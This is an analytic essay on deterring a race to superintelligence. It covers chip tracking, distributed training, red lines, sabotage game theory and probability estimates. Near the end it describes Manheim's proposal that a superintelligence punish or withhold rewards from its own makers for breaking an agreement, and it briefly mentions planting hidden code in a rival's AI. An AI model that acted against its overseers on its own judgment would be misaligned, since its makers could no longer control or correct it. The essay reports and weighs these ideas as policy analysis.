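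A project that small could hardly outpace rivals working at full speed, but it becomes a serious threat if they have agreed to slow down or stop. Dangerous secret projects are therefore harder to detect under a treaty than during a race, because they can be smaller.

Governments could also track chips from the factory and investigate any that go missing, but the count can be rough, as smuggling into China shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range wide enough to fill thirteen sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each. That uncertainty is not evidence that such sites exist. Many of the chips pass through a grey market with dozens of vendors, and Chinese law does not forbid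 selling them. But a foreign government could not rule out a secret project by subtracting the chips it knows about from the total.

A developer might also avoid notice by spreading the work over many places. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train models across distant datacentres with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale datacentre, but that a developer could train a large model across many sites too small to attract attention.

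Splitting a training run across many small sites wastes a lot of computing power, and larger runs waste a larger share. Rahman's simulation applies one penalty for splitting up the hardware and another for having to train a model of the wrong size. Multiplied together, they give the share of computing power used productively, which is about 78 percent in the smallest run and about 8 percent in the largest. The largest run is roughly one and a half times the estimated size of the one that produced GPT-5. These results assume very small sites with ordinary internet connections. A state could use bigger sites and faster links, which would waste less but be easier to find. It would also need people at every site, which is partly why Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers.

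All these methods are meant to detect hidden hardware, which an AI improving itself inside a known datacentre would not need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the hypothesis that fully automated AI research would start a runaway loop of such improvement. If better software alone could drive that loop, no new construction would reveal it. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the network traffic that distinguishes a training run stays inside the building. Outsiders would therefore need inspectors, hackers or an informant on the staff to learn that the work had changed.

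## Would rivals act, and would their threat deter?

Even if an informant comes forward and China learns in time that an American laboratory is sprinting to superintelligence, the Chinese government still has to decide that the project justifies an attack, carry it out, and count on Washington to stop rather than retaliate. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that it would do all three. Like most writers in the debate, they assumed that the United States would lead and China would attempt sabotage, but the reverse could happen.

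### Where would the line be?

Wildeford and Delaney think a leader could approach superintelligence by salami tactics, because AI improves gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event. The leader could add some computing power one quarter and start a slightly larger training run the next, without taking any step that seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM already has a red line, the intelligence recursion, which they think would clearly justify disruption. But that line is full automation, and a laboratory could get most of the benefit without reaching it. If a project would take researchers 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly while people do the rest, the project takes ten days. That is the tenfold speedup that *Superintelligence Strategy* supposed for a recursion, yet people are still doing a tenth of the work. Rendall and colleagues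 suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, since AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering.

Governments could draw the line earlier, at dangerous capabilities, but Abecassis explains in MIRI's critique why this is difficult. Capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is the best yet at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers, who know more about their models than a foreign rival does, can't predict how good the next one will be at finding security flaws, and they can make a model considerably more capable after training it.

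Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney's review for IAPS adds the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what a drone must do before NATO shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond. If nothing else makes the line clear, a first act of mild sabotage shows the other side that it has crossed it.

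So vagueness alone doesn't make MAIM fail, but it probably deters an open sprint better than a series of small advances. Both sides can recognise a blackout or a drone over Poland when it happens, and neither event gives the culprit anything like world domination. An AI leader, by contrast, gains a little from each small advance and can always hope that the next one won't provoke a response.

### Who deters whom?

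The cyberattack example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, as set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, to explain why China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the power grid, it may protect datacentres too. A missile strike would be riskier still, and China's leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to a more immediate risk of nuclear war.

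Current norms also favour the leader, because governments regard training an AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a datacentre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance fits that description, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They may be right, but the government that lost the datacentre would decide whether to retaliate, and it may not accept that the attack was self-defence.

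They also answer that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, when it rests on preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not anyone can trace it.

They are right that this removes some of the objections, but the saboteur would still fear retaliation. Staying anonymous would reduce that fear, but it would also weaken the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show the leader that its rivals are growing alarmed, and the leader would learn very little from an untraceable fault in a training run.

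### Delay or denial

It is also unclear how much damage an attack would do. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see easier targets in the poorly guarded laboratories and in the supply of the best AI chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years.

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays rather than failure. Developers watch a training run closely and can restore the last sound copy if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A datacentre's operators might catch a similar attack early and limit it by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects,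 and both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis calls these exercises a limited sample.

More drastic methods might work better. Delaney mentions nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years, but that threat is also among the least credible. A simpler option is for China to plant hidden code in an American model, or just claim that it has. The United States might then not trust its own AI with military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work.

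Rivals could also lose their milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better surveillance through AI may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Nothing to lose

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that even if sabotage usually works, the threat of it gives a state little reason to halt its AI development. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts suffers essentially the same loss as the victim of a maiming attack, "loss of the program".

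In an example with invented numbers, superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, the programme costs 10, and sabotage stops it four times out of five. A leader that carries on has a one-in-five chance of winning 100, which is worth 20, so after paying for the programme it expects to come out 10 ahead. It should carry on, because giving up would get it nothing.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much the leader could gain. If a government believes it is competing for permanent security, the threat of delay is a weak deterrent, and rivals would have to threaten something outside the AI programme. In the example, a rival that also did 20 worth of damage elsewhere whenever its sabotage succeeded would turn the leader's expected gain of 10 into a loss of 6. But that is deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. Abecassis also accepts that leaders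 are often cautious, and that some might refuse a gamble they would probably lose even if its expected value were positive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to race. Its rivals would begin with mild sabotage and signal that worse was coming. The leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it still refused to negotiate or to open its project to outside scrutiny, everyone would know what it was doing and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

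Protection would plausibly slow the leader, but it might also work. If it raises the cost of the programme from 10 to 25 and changes nothing else, the leader expects to lose 5 and should stop. If it also doubles the chance of finishing to 40 percent, the leader expects to gain 15, more than the 10 it expected when facing the same sabotage without protection. The reply is therefore strongest while protection is expensive and only partly effective. Hendrycks and Khoja think protection would be slow and expensive for now, and even a temporary delay gives a rival time to catch up.

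The claim about intent is weaker. A state with a harmless project would also protect it after an attack, so hardening is little evidence of intent. Refusing to talk or to admit inspectors is stronger evidence, although a government might refuse because it didn't want to reward the attack.

The example also leaves out what the leader gets in return for stopping. If its rival stops too, the leader keeps its independence, and any settlement worth more than 10 beats carrying on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related point with a model of first strikes. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so it should strike first only if the prize exceeds

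(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the destruction the state suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is a cost it pays either way. Let *I* be 10 and *D* be 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the chance is one in ten, it must exceed 9,100. Arsenals that can survive a first strike push the threshold so high that waiting is the obvious choice.

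In the race to AGI that the paper models, a state that waits loses whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. A threat of sabotage is therefore much more likely to work if the state making it also credibly promises to hold back its own AI projects. Delaney thinks China would probably be willing to make that promise, since attacking American projects while racing ahead with its own would invite escalation.

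### How likely is an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examined three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might tempt states into preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that states were more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

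That makes war seem less likely, but it also weakens the case for MAIM, which needs the leader to fear an attack before it reaches superintelligence. It doesn't rule out covert sabotage, which falls well short of war. But it suggests that the winner of a sprint might be more willing to use force against rivals who are catching up than those rivals had been to use it against the winner.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from RAND's research that the danger of an attack depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. It saw a dilemma for policy advisers, because explaining superintelligence to a government might make it more likely to attack, while keeping quiet would leave it ignorant of something important. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or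 the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But either might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the other side's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, though by then it would have little time left to act.

In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the whole chain:

1. China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70 percent).
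2. Given that, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney thought the second step was uncertain because starting such a campaign would be hard psychologically and institutionally, though less so if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

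Delaney multiplies the figures on the grounds that the premises are "largely independent", but the calculation doesn't require independence. If each figure is the probability given the steps before it, as the premises are worded, the product is correct however closely the steps are linked. The figures do have to be conditional, though. China is more likely to attack if it expects Washington to give way, so if its expectations are at all accurate, Washington will give way more often when China attacks than it would in general. If Washington gave way in 80 percent of those cases, the total would be 34 percent.

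The 25 percent is the chance that the six-month delay happens and the United States then gives in. The chance of the delay alone is 42 percent on Delaney's own figures, because the second step already includes it. The second step would also fail if China's threat worked so well that China never had to attack, which is the outcome that supporters of MAIM want most. The total is sensitive to the inputs too. Putting each step at 80 percent gives 51 percent, and putting each at 50 percent gives 12.5 percent.

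The first step looks weakest for now. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual and care about spreading AI through the economy as well as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views might let a real sprint go ahead, though Delaney expects China's awareness to grow a lot in the coming years.

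### Breaking out of a standoff

Even a successful threat could encourage secrecy, because it deters only projects that rivals can find. Delaney observes that if Washington expected China to attack and the US to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A standoff might have to last years or decades while both sides developed superintelligence slowly and safely. Unless each side could verify that the other was complying, both would feel pressure to secretly break out first.

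Some alternatives to MAIM proposed in 2026 could make hiding easier. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, because he and his RAND colleagues fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would back the promise with resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that no attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

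Hiding and dispersing US AI projects would make a first strike less tempting. But Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence on China's AI programmes, and China could hide and disperse its projects too. The resulting loss of visibility may be tolerable if AI advances as gradually as he expects, but it would help a secret sprinter if a sudden leap is possible.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a race carries three risks: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Aschenbrenner had argued that a healthy lead would let America slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war first, and that Washington would choose to use its lead to work on safety. They recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.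 This research would do little to prevent a breakout, but would improve the odds that whoever reached superintelligence first knew how to control it.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes to make breaking out less attractive through a public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules on building superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. Manheim expects the superintelligence itself to enforce the agreement. A system that shared human values would understand treachery, and if it learned how its makers had got ahead, it could withhold rewards from them or even punish them. If the agreement were famous enough, it would be hard to keep out of the system's training data.

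Unlike sabotage, enforcement by the sprinter's own AI would not require anyone to discover the sprint in time. But it would deter a sprint only if the sprinter expected its AI to enforce the agreement against it. Manheim admits that a state might build a system that served its makers and ignored their broken promises, but argues that this would be self-defeating because nobody could trust such a system. A government sprinting for dominance may well disagree, since it wants an AI that follows its orders. The penalty must also be large enough. If a state would gain 100 units from a sprint and sees only a one-in-ten chance that its AI would enforce the agreement, the penalty must exceed 1,000 units to make the sprint look like a bad bet.
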